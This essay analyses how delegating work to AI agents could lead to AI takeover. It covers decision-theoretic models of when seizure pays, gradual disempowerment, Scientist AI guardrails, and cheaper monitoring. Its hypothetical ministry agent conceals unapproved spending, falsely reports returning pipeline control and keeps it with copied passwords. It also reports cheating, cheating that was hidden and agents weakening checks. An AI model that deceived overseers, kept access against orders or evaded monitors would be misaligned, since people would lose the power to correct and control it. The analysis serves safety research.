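Carlsmith thinks automated factories, laboratories, weapons and power grids would be much easier for a misaligned system to control than ones that need human labour. To use people, it would have to pay, persuade, deceive or threaten them, and any of them might refuse or tell someone. Suppose an improper order needs 20 people to carry it out, and each independently has a 90% chance of complying. All 20 would comply only about 12% of the time. If machines that always obey replaced 15 of them, the order would be carried out about 59% of the time.

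In the same way, automation would help a human seize power. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Barak worries about a government whose AI staff would never leak, resign or blow the whistle when told to pursue its political opponents.

Trust is a different kind of asset because people may grant it on evidence that cannot support it. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem. Lear's two elder daughters flatter him while he is deciding how to divide his kingdom and show their contempt once they have it. An AI system's record comes entirely from the period when people could still correct it or switch it off, and nobody can reliably test how it would behave once they no longer could.

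These advantages can vary. Carlsmith expects a world with such capable agents to have much better defences too, some built with AI, and an agent's hacking skill matters only relative to the security of its time. Employers also decide how much access to give agents. For example, a spending limit of $500 a day would give an agent some money, but not enough to buy a data centre.

### When would it pay to stop cooperating?

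Carlsmith's example of the employee who might rob her company included her dislike of stealing and of getting caught. Without those, and with failure worth nothing, the rule for a misaligned system is simpler. It acts when

chance of success × value of success > value of continued cooperation

If success is worth 1 and continued cooperation is worth 0.3, the system acts when its chance of success is above 30%. The table shows one such system as people delegate more to it. The numbers are illustrative.

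| Situation | Chance of success | Value of cooperation | Does it act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before delegation | 10% | 0.3 | No |
| After delegation, with a slightly better position | 50% | 0.4 | Yes |
| After delegation, with a much better position | 50% | 0.6 | No |
| People start to take the position away | 50% | 0.1 | Yes |

Delegation raises the chance that an attempt to seize power succeeds from 10% to 50%, but it also makes cooperation worth more. A system that wants computing power for its own project may get most of what it could use by keeping its delegated role. Delegation can therefore make an attempt more or less likely, depending on whether it adds more to what the system could take or to what it would lose by trying.

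The value of failure may also differ from zero. If it is −1 in the first example, the necessary chance of success rises from 30% to 65%. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith observes that the classic arguments for AI takeover hardly discuss what failure would mean for the AI, because they assume that it would win easily. He adds that the prize may also be damaged. A system gets less from success if it has to wreck a country's industry to take control of it, or share control with other AI systems.

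The last row of the table is worrying because it concerns people who are trying to be careful. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) studies a system that earns the same reward in every period until people shut it down. If the system seizes power, it gives up one period's reward and possibly something more, but nobody can shut it down afterward. In the paper's example, the system values each period at 99% of the one before and faces a 1% risk of shutdown per period. Cooperation is then worth about 50 periods' reward, and seizure is worth 99 before any additional loss. Seizure is therefore better for the system unless the additional loss exceeds about 49 periods' reward.

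Saklakov assumes that an attempt always succeeds. If it can fail, and a failed attempt is worth nothing, the same figures give the lowest chance of success at which an attempt would be worth making, provided it has no other downside.

| Risk of shutdown per period | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 51% |
| 10% | 9% |

A system can have less reason to seize power when people depend on it, because they are unlikely to switch it off, but their dependence also makes an attempt more likely to succeed. If people then become suspicious and start discussing a shutdown, a much lower chance of success is enough to give the system reason to try. Saklakov proves that no stable peace exists when the system would lose nothing by confronting people and both sides know it, because people would then try to shut it down first.

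Salib and Goldstein (2026) similarly argue that, under present law, people and AI systems are likely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma where each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other. They propose letting AI systems make contracts and own property, which would make peaceful cooperation more valuable to those systems. But the same rights could also give a system resources that improve its chances if it did turn on people.

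Saklakov's system becomes more dangerous as it becomes more patient. If it values each period at only 90% of the one before and faces the same 1% risk of shutdown, seizure would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to succeed. The economist Henry Thompson finds the opposite in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which imagines an AI system that cares nothing for people but wants the zinc they produce. The system trades if a government can credibly punish theft. If no government can, but several such systems compete, people can move to whichever takes least. Even a system with no rivals has a reason to leave people something, since people who lose everything produce little.

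The last case depends on patience. The system taxes people instead of taking everything if

value of the next period relative to this one ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

Here *S* is what it gets by taking everything once, *T* is what a tax brings in each period, and *s* is what it can still take each period afterward. If *S* = 10, *T* = 6 and *s* = 2, it taxes people as long as it values the next period at least half as much as the present one. Saklakov's model gives the system no such reason for restraint, because the system earns just as much after confronting people as before.

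Which model is closer to the truth therefore depends on whether the AI system still needs people's work, and delegation reduces that need. If machines kept producing after people gave up, *s* might rise to 5, and the system would have to value the next period at 80% of the present one. If *s* rose to 6, people would not be protected however patient the system was. A system that taxes people at will has already seized power. Thompson gives reasons to expect such a system to rule less harshly than people fear, but no reason to expect it to give the power back.

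Matthew Barnett, a researcher who commented on Carlsmith's framework, thinks an AI system might never need to seize anything. One that wanted paperclips could sell its services and buy an enormous number of them, without the expense of a war or the risk of losing one. Barnett argued that making takeover easier would not necessarily make it the better choice, because its advantage over lawful trade might also shrink. Another commenter expected a misaligned system to place almost no value on anything people would let it have. If it valued cooperation only 2% as much as a successful takeover, a 3% chance of success would be enough to justify an attempt. Both positions are consistent with Carlsmith's framework, and no experiment has measured how much a capable AI system would value what it could get lawfully.

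### An electricity ministry

Suppose a ministry runs a country's electricity grid with 400 operators. It buys an AI system that forecasts demand and suggests which power stations to run. At first the operators make every change themselves. Then a neighbouring country lets AI agents run its grid, its electricity becomes cheaper, and manufacturers threaten to move there. In response, the ministry lets its system start and stop power stations and buy fuel without approval. Bills fall and there are no blackouts.

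In the third year, an auditor notices that the agent has been renting extra computing power and splitting the bill into amounts too small to need a signature. The agent says it wanted to improve its forecasts, which have improved. Engineers cancel the contract, retrain the agent and tighten the spending rules, and it never happens again. The ministry can't tell whether the retraining removed the tendency or taught the agent to hide it, but suppose the agent learned to hide it.

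Over the next four years the ministry closes its control rooms to save money and keeps 30 operators. The agent now also schedules repairs, issues staff passes and drafts the minister's briefings. In the eighth winter, hackers attack the grid during a cold spell, and the minister gives the agent control of the gas pipelines for 30 days. It handles the crisis well. After the 30 days, the minister orders it to hand the pipelines back. The agent reports that it has done so, but it keeps operating them with passwords it copied during the emergency.

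| Time | What the agent has | Status | What it would take to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | A screen for suggestions | Tool AI | Operators ignore it |
| Year 2 | Control of power stations | Delegation | Operators take over within minutes |
| Year 3 | Computing power that nobody approved | Small seizure, corrected | Engineers cancel a contract |
| Year 7 | Control of the grid, repairs and passes | Delegation | Six months of rationed power while new operators train |
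| Year 8, first 30 days | Emergency control of gas pipelines | Delegation | The same, in winter and under attack |
| Year 8, day 31 | The pipelines, against orders | Seizure | A blackout, if technicians can get into the buildings |

From outside, day 31 looks the same as day 30. The minister discovers that the agent has taken control when an order to close a valve has no effect. Technicians set out to disconnect the agent, but it has sent the only nearby crew to a repair at the other end of the country, and the technicians' passes no longer open the doors. The minister might still cut power to the agent's computers, which would end the seizure but leave several million people without heating.

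Under the toy rule, the handover order was the dangerous moment because it reduced what the agent could gain by cooperating while the agent still had the means to resist. But the last chance to reverse course easily came years earlier, before the ministry closed the control rooms. At that point, the only evidence against the agent was one irregular computing bill, which had an innocent explanation.

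An agent without a hidden aim could behave the same way on day 31. It might keep control of the pipelines because it calculated that people would die otherwise. Similarly, agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiments resisted deletion more often when their memory held a clinic's only notes. The agent would still be keeping power that the minister was trying to withdraw, but unlike an agent with a hidden aim, it might hand the pipelines back once the weather improved.

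### Rivals and early warnings

The ministry's agent had no equal in its own country, but a real economy would contain many powerful systems. This was part of why Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted Christiano's sequence. He argued that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police each other. He compared them to national leaders. The world might not recover if every leader launched a coup at once, but that does not make it likely that they will.

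Dai replied that influential systems might still prefer a catastrophe if they expected people eventually to take back their influence, or to hand over even more of it in an emergency. The systems would not need a strong pact to act together. Many Chinese military commanders became warlords around the same time in the early twentieth century without one. Under the toy rule, a shared crisis could lead many systems to act at once. If each of ten systems would act once its chance of success reached 40%, and a war raises that chance from 5% to 50% for all of them, all ten have reason to act in the same week even if they have never communicated.

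But that 50% has to account for opposition. If half of the country's powerful systems are loyal and would defend it, the chance might stay at 20% even in a war, and none of the ten would act. Ngo thought the central question was whether the systems that stood to gain could coordinate while others opposed them. Coordination seemed difficult to Ngo if each system was about as powerful as a company is now, and fairly easy if each was as powerful as a country. Dai's merged economy would remove this protection because the country would have no other system to object.

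Barak gives a reason to expect AI systems to check each other in practice. He describes the misalignment of current models as "bounded", meaning that their failures stay related to the task they were given. A model may cheat at its task or ignore obvious limits to finish it, but it does not pretend to work while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If he is right, an agent and a monitor with different instructions share no goal that would give them a reason to collude. Adding monitors then makes detection more likely, and the monitors can safely be more capable than the agent.

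Barak offers this only as an impression. He accepts that scheming might emerge in more capable models, but he expects careful monitoring during training and use to reveal it. Karnofsky's story includes a case that would defeat this monitoring, in which an AI system robs a bank after the bank's own AI systems switch off the security there. A ministry that used copies of one model as both agent and monitor would be relying heavily on Barak being right.

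People might also notice early failures and correct the problem in time. One reader who commented on *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* thought most failures would be easy to notice, since a car that drives to the wrong place annoys its passenger and a bank that loses money calls the police. Developers could also keep automatic records and separate the system that makes a plan from the one that carries it out. Karnofsky agreed that such measures offered some hope, but he expected people to be constantly tempted to skip them because they would almost never see anything go wrong. He pointed out that human employees hide cut corners and officials plot coups, and that sometimes nobody notices until it is too late.

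The reader answered that sloppy code is very different from a coup, and that a model trained on people's approval might repeat a mistake its judges had missed but would not distinguish between work they liked and work whose faults they had overlooked. That was a reasonable view of the chatbots of the time. It is harder to hold after the Claude Mythos incident, in which a model submitted a worse solution to hide its cheating, though hiding cheating on a single task is still far from plotting over several years.

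Carlsmith thinks correction could well be enough to avert catastrophe. A frightening incident can lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, and people have held back from powerful technologies before. Nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. A small example from AI is OpenAI's two-week pause in training after its agents compromised its research infrastructure.

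But he gives several reasons not to rely on warnings. More capable systems are better at predicting which attempts people would detect, so warnings may become rarer while the underlying problem remains. Some developers will also continue despite warnings. In the case of climate change, scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions were still a growing problem when Carlsmith wrote in 2021. A system that has behaved well for years may also stop doing so because of what others do, for example if another misaligned system has disrupted society enough to improve the first system's chances.

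The outcome might also fall somewhere between correction and complete loss of control. Carlsmith considers cases where an AI system has made so many copies of itself that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. People might decide to live with it and share power instead. One of Christiano's commenters imagined a world where AI systems had taken over some countries while others remained under human control. Carlsmith doubts that such an arrangement would last, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons and plenty of opportunities to increase its share.

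## Does delegation have to come before seizure?

The electricity ministry's agent could keep the gas pipelines because the ministry had already put it in charge of them. Not everyone who worries about losing control of AI expects delegation to be followed by seizure. Some researchers think delegation would be enough without any seizure, and some think a seizure could come before most people had delegated anything important. Others expect the danger of seizure to pass before then, or expect people to delegate a great deal and stay in control.

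### Losing control without a seizure

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if no AI system ever tried to gain power. They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because someone pays them to work. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, who can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence people have through their work is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society without it.

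Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. If AI can do nearly all mental work, people may have no other work to move to. Firms and individuals would also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would make people less able to compete and automation more attractive.

Consumer spending is about 70% of the American economy. Suppose human households do 70% of all spending and AI-run firms, buying things for their own operations, do the other 30%. If households' spending grows by 2% a year and the firms' by 15%, households will spend about 49% more after 20 years, but their share of the total will have fallen to about 17%. Kulveit and colleagues use the term *relative* disempowerment for this situation, in which people get richer while the economy increasingly produces things for AI-run firms.

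Relative disempowerment could become *absolute*, meaning that people struggle to meet basic needs, if AI-run firms compete with them for the same scarce resources. Total spending in the example grows almost sixfold. If land prices rose as fast, households could afford only a quarter as much land as before.

Governments could come to need people less in the same way. Countries that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues note that their governments can become more independent of those citizens. Taxes on AI companies might have the same effect everywhere. In culture, harmful ideas have depended on living people to hold and spread them, so an idea that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. AI systems that write and share material could spread such ideas without human followers.

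Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example of culture that spreads partly through machines. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users' posts and news stories about Sydney entered later models' training data. Other companies' models can now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on government to correct the economy, or on voters to correct the government, can just move the problem. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it prevents poverty, but its citizens then depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

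Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, told a similar story in 2021 about many AI-run firms. Companies first buy software that recommends more profitable decisions, then let it run the company, because automated companies negotiate and respond faster. Automated mining, construction, energy and manufacturing firms increasingly trade with each other, until together they can operate without outside suppliers. Without plotting against anyone, they keep increasing production and eventually use up or destroy things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch stressed that it hardly matters which firm goes first, because if one holds back, another takes its place.

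In Critch's story, people eventually realise what is happening and want to stop the companies, but by then the companies' facilities are too well defended. Christiano described a similar moment on the podcast AXRP (2021). If people delegated all their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, he said, they would have nobody else to do it, and "that system could clearly stop you". Keeping power that people are trying to withdraw is a form of seizure, so these accounts may include a late, undramatic seizure. Another researcher has complained that gradual scenarios like Christiano's mislead readers into thinking that no robot army takes over, when by that stage every serious army would be robotic.

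Delegation alone is a distinct danger only if people fail to take power back for some reason other than AI systems resisting. That could easily happen even if every AI system did as its owner asked. Each country might refuse to go first for fear of its rivals, or shareholders might block a change that would cost them money.

Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss: *domination*, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; *incapacitation*, in which people can no longer build good lives; and *disenfranchisement*, in which humanity no longer influences the course of civilisation. Relative disempowerment is mainly disenfranchisement, and people might live comfortably for a long time before noticing it.

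### A fast advance inside one laboratory

Christiano's best-known scenario takes place in a world that already uses AI widely. But in *What failure looks like* he acknowledged that wide use is less likely if AI improves faster. If progress were fast enough, he expected the same basic problems, "just occurring within an AI lab rather than across the world".

Suppose an ordinary company takes two years to hand a department over to a new AI system, while a laboratory's agents speed up its research so much that within six months its best system goes from helping programmers to outperforming every human expert. The rest of the economy would still be using older, weaker systems when the laboratory built one that might be able to seize power. Customers would have had no chance to choose it, and people would still run the electricity grid.

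A system that tried to seize power before much had been delegated to it would lack most of the money, access and trust that delegation supplies, so it would have to be much more capable to succeed. It would still have some resources, because a laboratory that automates its research gives agents its code, experiments and a great deal of computing power. These are especially useful to a system trying to copy or improve itself.

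This route therefore weakens the claim that *society* has to delegate first, though one company still has to. Competition still plays a part, because a laboratory in a race has more reason to automate its research and less time to check the results. Christiano gave the route only a few sentences, which don't explain how a system that controlled a laboratory would come to control a country. Wide delegation would make that step easier.

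### Alignment first, disempowerment afterwards

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, puts the dangers in the opposite order. In his Phase 1, people have to align AI with its users' intentions and prevent catastrophic misuse. If they fail, they may lose control early and abruptly. If they succeed, they reach Phase 2, in which AI is better than people at almost everything and people still have to find a way to stay in charge.

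Mowshowitz expects them to fail at this by default. Even if everyone had a superhumanly capable AI system that obeyed only its user, competition would push people, companies and governments to give their systems an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible, and leave them to pursue it. The systems need not be misaligned, disobey anyone, revolt or work together against humanity.

He also distinguishes the point of no return from the visible disaster. He quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who thought competition or psychological manipulation could cause an irrecoverable loss of control within one to five years, but that human extinction would take 10 to 20 because robotics is difficult. If so, people could lose their last chance to change course long before they saw any sign of the disaster.

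The order also affects whether people could prevent gradual disempowerment by asking aligned AI how to do it. Mowshowitz thinks this might work, though he would not want to rely on it. It would fail if people had already taken steps they could not reverse, such as making extremely capable AI available to everyone.

One commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* objected that the two phases overlap. Some people already want to mobilize their country for a life-or-death struggle over AI, and the commenter thought such forces would be far easier to stir up than to control. Rivalry between states and companies, which Mowshowitz puts in Phase 2, would then make alignment harder to solve in Phase 1. This seems right, given that leaders of AI companies say they would slow down if their rivals did. It also brings Mowshowitz's account closer to the sequential one, since the pressure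 to delegate would exist before anyone knew whether the systems were aligned.

Another commenter doubted that Phase 2 would be so difficult, arguing that people could stay in charge if their AI systems fully accepted correction. Such a system would be an extension of its user, like a prosthetic leg, whereas an independent agent is more like a servant who carries you around in a chair.

A co-author of the disempowerment paper replied that giving everyone a faithful AI representative might still not solve problems that require people to act together. The co-author imagined monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city, some of them with loyal human representatives. Other people in the city have no monkeys to look after, so they get richer faster. Eventually they bid so much for the land that even monkeys with investments have to sell, and the monkeys then go broke paying rent, although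 none of their representatives betrayed them. The co-author was not certain of this and thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter.

### Delegation that people keep control of

The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, did not find the paper convincing. He asked when humans had ever been in control. He also pointed out that a lone person has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but societies hardly ever unite in that way. He thought AI systems in China and America were unlikely to collude, so "checks and balances forever" was the more likely result.

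Mowshowitz answered that the paper never assumed collusion. He argued that checks and balances among people do not protect monkeys, and he saw no reason why those among AI systems would protect people. This is a fair defense of the gradual disempowerment argument, but Cowen's point is stronger against a seizure that requires many AI systems to act together, which Ngo had also doubted.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an August 2025 critique of the paper, holds that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or leave power concentrated in a few people's hands. It guesses that other kinds are about ten times less likely than those two dangers. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, arguing that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so refusing to let aligned AI systems decide could be a grave mistake.

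Much of this disagreement is about ownership. In the spending example above, human shareholders might own the AI-run firms and could spend the profits as they liked. People as a group would then still direct most of the economy. Those who owned no shares might have very little influence, but power would be concentrated among other people rather than lost to machines.

In the discussion of the critique, one of the paper's authors answered that ownership can become a formality. The British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, still collects money in the king's name. Its medieval forerunners collected what the king wanted and he could spend it, but today he has no real say in how much is collected or how it is spent.

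Another participant objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and after the French executed Louis XVI, British kings gave up the rest of their power more willingly. The participant thought the equivalent would be AI systems violently taking over some countries, after which other countries would surrender to their own AI systems without a fight. Seizure would then come first and encourage delegation elsewhere.

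They also disagreed about whether AI systems could grow rich themselves. The critic expected competition among copies to push their earnings down to the cost of the computing they run on, leaving them nothing to save. A defender of the paper replied that, by the same reasoning, no company could ever grow. Some companies earn more than their costs and turn the surplus into a lasting advantage, and some AI systems might too.

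The ownership argument is a good reason to doubt that *everyone* would lose power while every AI system remained obedient. But it holds only if owners can tell what their systems are doing and are able to change it. Owners who couldn't see the harm would have no reason to stop, and even those who saw it might carry on for fear of losing to competitors.

### How one danger could increase the other

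A forum exchange about the original paper contains the clearest statement of how the two dangers are connected. A critic expected power to end up with a few people, or with plainly misaligned AI, instead of slipping away from humanity altogether. He assumed that owners would remain able to keep their AI systems from lying flagrantly or tampering with measurements, that no powerful society would give AI systems strong property rights before it had good reason to trust them, and that there would be no world war desperate enough to make people risk everything. If so, politicians and shareholders could still notice obviously bad results and replace the systems responsible.

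The critic was far from sure of the first condition, and put the chance that AI systems able to replace people would scheme against them at perhaps 20%. Even without scheming, he saw perhaps a 10% chance that they would lie flagrantly despite some effort by developers to prevent it. He wanted a concrete story in which shareholders lost their purchasing power as well.

One of the paper's authors, speaking only for themselves, agreed with much of this. The author expected the condition about AI rights to fail first, in practice if not in law, because competition would push people to give AI systems the power to decide. The author conceded that the paper said little about AI takeover. They explained that one reason for studying gradual disempowerment was that it makes a takeover more likely, much as races do but more generally.

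A race makes a takeover more likely by giving developers reasons to skip precautions. Dependence on AI can weaken precautions throughout society. A government that has lost its experienced staff is less able to test the systems it buys, and a public that gets its news and advice from AI may be slow to support restrictions on it. The 2025 critique also accepts part of this reasoning, but prefers to call it competitive pressure to hand power to misaligned AI.

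That pressure could exist even if researchers knew how to align AI. Suppose a reliably aligned agent costs 30% more to run than one that is merely well behaved in tests. Firms that chose the cheaper agent would save money, and the aligned one would go unused wherever competition was fierce. One participant in the discussion expected such trade-offs to be severe.

Delegation could also make a seizure more harmful. Even terrible governments have seldom killed or starved a large share of their citizens, perhaps partly because they needed people to work. As in Thompson's model, a misaligned AI system would lose that reason for restraint once machines did the work.

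The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction between *decisive* and *accumulative* risks. A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superhuman AI system. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms, including manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption. None of these would be catastrophic alone, but together they weaken a society until some shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from.

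Each kind can make the other more likely. Years of disinformation and failing institutions would leave fewer people able to notice or resist a takeover. A failed takeover attempt could still wreck infrastructure and trust, and a frightened government might then give its remaining AI systems emergency powers, as the electricity ministry did after the hackers' attack.

Kasirzadeh's distinction concerns how a catastrophe unfolds, which is a separate matter from whether AI systems seek power.

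| | Gradual | Sudden |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems seek power** | An agent quietly keeps a little extra access every year | A misaligned system escapes from a laboratory and disables its opponents |
| **No AI system seeks power** | Firms and governments replace people until few have any influence | A race to build more persuasive AI leaves most people unable to judge what is true within months |

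The sequence from delegation to seizure begins in the bottom-left cell, may stay in the top-left cell for years, and could end in the top-right cell.

### Why the order changes an estimate

Suppose there is a 60% chance that society will delegate heavily to AI agents. Suppose also that the chance of a seizure is 20% if it does and 5% if it doesn't. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The total chance of a seizure is

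0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%

If people halved the chance of heavy delegation to 30%, the total risk of a seizure would fall to 9.5%. If delegation and seizure were independent, the same reduction in delegation would not change that risk. Under the stronger version of the sequential claim, in which a seizure cannot happen without delegation, it would halve the risk.

| Assumption | Chance of seizure with a 60% chance of heavy delegation | With a 30% chance |
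|---|---|---|
| Delegation raises the chance from 5% to 20% | 14% | 9.5% |
| Seizure requires delegation (20% with it, 0% without) | 12% | 6% |
| The two are independent (14% either way) | 14% | 14% |

Listing the dangers separately can obscure how one affects another. One participant in the discussion of the original paper put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy at around 40%, and the chance of a direct takeover by scheming AI at about 10% after safety measures. These estimates do not show whether preventing the first group of outcomes would make a direct takeover less likely.

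Even a real difference between 20% and 5% might not mean that delegation causes seizures. An intense race could cause both by making firms hand over decisions and laboratories skip safety tests. If the skipped tests accounted for the whole difference, a law that reduced delegation without slowing the race would leave the total at 14%.

Less delegation could also shift the danger into laboratories. If laboratories that could not sell autonomous agents used them for their own research instead, the chance of a seizure without heavy delegation might rise from 5% to 12%. With a 30% chance of heavy delegation, the total chance of a seizure would then be 14.4%, slightly higher than before.

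These figures leave out the possibility that delegation is harmful by itself. In the original example, there is a 48% chance of heavy delegation without a seizure. If a quarter of those cases ended with people permanently losing their influence, that would add 12 percentage points, bringing the combined risk to 26%. Halving the chance of heavy delegation would then reduce the combined risk to 15.5%. Someone who believes Kulveit and colleagues therefore has a strong reason to limit delegation even if doing so has no effect on seizures.

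### What would favour each account

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, separately from the shares of labour and capital, as well as how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. These figures would show whether people were delegating more, but four of the five accounts below, all except the laboratory route, predict that they will. Telling the accounts apart therefore requires more specific observations.

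| Account | What would favour it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation makes seizure easier | Agents with more access make more serious attempts to exceed or keep it, and reliance on them makes the attempts harder to reverse | Attempts are as common and as damaging where agents have little access |
| Delegation alone is enough | People lose influence over obedient AI systems and cannot agree to take it back | Voters or owners regularly reverse unpopular delegation, even at some cost |
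| Seizure inside one laboratory | AI improves much faster inside laboratories than other organisations can adopt it, and serious incidents happen before release | Progress is slow enough for wide use to come first |
| Alignment first, disempowerment afterwards | Researchers can show that highly capable systems are aligned while people's influence keeps shrinking | Race pressure leads developers to release systems they know to be misaligned |
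| Delegation under human control | Firms and governments withdraw powers from agents quickly and cheaply, including in emergencies | Owners keep formal authority but cannot explain or change what their systems do |

Attempts to take away an agent's access may be the most informative cases. If the agent resists, that supports the sequential account. If it complies but the organisation cannot manage without it, that supports gradual disempowerment. If the work continues with little trouble, people are probably still in control. Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents resist, but their simulated organisations did not depend on the agents, so the experiment could not show whether people who depended on an agent would have insisted on removing its access.

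## What could stop the sequence?

People could interrupt the path from delegation to seizure by building powerful AI that is not an agent, making human oversight efficient enough to keep, removing the advantage that careless competitors gain, or making sure they can take back whatever they delegate. Whoever acts first is usually put at a disadvantage, and a measure that works only if everyone adopts it at once is much harder to carry out.

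### Powerful AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks people could get many of the benefits of advanced AI without building general-purpose agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes *Scientist AI*, a system that explains and predicts events but has no goals of its own. One part of it would generate theories that might explain the data. Another would use those theories to answer questions and attach a probability to each answer.

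Considering several theories matters most when the most likely one is wrong. Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to delete some old files. One theory, which is 95% likely, is that deletion is harmless. The other, which is 5% likely, is that a hospital still uses the files and deleting them has a 10% chance of causing serious harm. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would report no danger, but averaging over both gives a 0.5% chance of serious harm.

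Bengio and colleagues try to train the system so that it doesn't choose answers for their effects, since that would make it goal-directed. The system would learn to match a fixed body of evidence and would never be rewarded for the effects of its answers. It could also make each prediction as if it did not exist, so an election forecast, for example, would ignore its own influence on voters. The training problem has a single best solution, and they expect more computing power to bring the system closer to it. They contrast this with current AI systems, which seem to become more prone to deception with more training.

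They also want to use Scientist AI as a *guardrail* for agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action causes harm and block it if that probability exceeded a limit set by people. If deleting the files saves $100 and the possible harm would cost $1 million, the break-even limit is 0.01%, and the guardrail would block the deletion if its estimate were higher. An agent that takes 10,000 actions, each with an independent 0.01% chance of harm, has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. A firm might accept that risk when the harm is only financial, but the limit would have to be far lower for anything catastrophic.

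The 2025 paper sets out a research plan, not a working system. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, that June to develop it.

The argument that agents outperform tools still applies to Scientist AI as a replacement for agents. Bengio and colleagues say it could design experiments without reinforcement learning, which answers part of Branwen's point about choosing what to learn from. It might therefore do well in research, where waiting a day for a person hardly matters. But a company that sold only predictions would lose customers who want finished software or trades made within a second. Anyone with access to a good enough predictor could also turn it into an agent with the short program that Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011.

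The guardrail has better prospects because it doesn't have to compete with agents. A firm could buy an agent and a guardrail together, and the agent would wait for approval from the guardrail instead of a person. Claude Code's classifier already works in roughly this way, though it is not a Scientist AI. The main objection is that the guardrail has to understand what the agent is doing, and a much more capable agent might find a harmful plan that the guardrail rates as safe.

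Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, makes a political case for tool AI. In the 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, he argued that controllable AI would deliver most of what people want from the technology, and that a race to build AGI would have no winner because nobody would control the result. His definition of tool AI is broader than Karnofsky's and could include a self-driving car. He expects each government to restrict uncontrollable AI for its own protection, then press other countries to do the same.

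If leaders agree with him, a country loses little by going first, since it gives up something it would not want. Suppose a government values winning the race at 10 and losing control of AI at −100. Building AGI is then better than a world without it only if the chance of losing control is below about 9%. Leaders who think the chance is 2% will still build it. Leaders who think it is 20% may also build it if they expect a rival to do so anyway and impose the same risk on them.

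### Cheaper checks

Firms can make human oversight cheaper by having AI do more of the reading, or by having people review only the few actions where a mistake would be permanent.

In Anthropic's tests, a classifier stopped 89% of dangerous commands and paid testers stopped 13.6%. If a firm used both and their mistakes were independent, together they would stop about 90.5%. Adding a person to review every command would therefore stop another 1.5% of dangerous commands, but every command would have to wait for approval.

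A human reviewer could do more good by checking only the actions that look irreversible. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 actions by other companies' agents, only about 0.8% looked irreversible. At one minute each, reviewing every action would take about 16,600 hours, while reviewing only the irreversible ones would take about 133. A firm could spend ten minutes on each irreversible action and still use 92% less time than it would by reviewing every action for one minute. Competition would put little pressure on firms to drop a check that takes so little time.

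Deciding which actions are irreversible is hard. In Anthropic's sample, Claude made that judgement. Steps that look harmless one at a time can do permanent damage together. For example, an agent could copy a password, which seems easy to undo, and then use the copy to keep control of a gas pipeline. Firms would probably need to treat any action that gives an agent more access as irreversible, even if a person could formally cancel that access later.

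For some software, a computer can do the checking with near certainty. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a partner called Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. It had to fix bugs in some of them first. This kind of work used to be too expensive for most software. Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

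Finding a proof is hard, but checking one only requires applying fixed rules, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. A firm could therefore accept proved code from an agent it did not trust. The first firm to do this has to pay someone to state exactly what the software should do. But it may get fewer faults and faster approval, so competitors might copy it even if no law requires it.

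A proof covers only the property someone wrote down. One of Anthropic's proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A payment program could have a similar proof and still send money to the wrong person. As proofs become easier to produce, people spend less of their time reading code and more of it specifying what they want.

Where no proof is available, someone has to check the AI system that monitors the agents. A firm can plant dangerous actions and count how many the monitor catches. A monitor that catches all of 300 planted actions could still miss about 1% of them in the long run. That figure applies only to dangers like the planted ones, and an agent trying to evade the monitor would look for a different kind. Using another developer's model as the monitor makes it less likely that the agent and the monitor share a blind spot,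 though models trained on similar text may share many.

Adding another AI system to watch the monitor raises the same problem. A firm needs at least one check that does not rely on an AI system's good intentions, such as a proof checker or a person with time to investigate a few cases thoroughly. It also has to keep agents from weakening its checks, as two of OpenAI's coding agents did.

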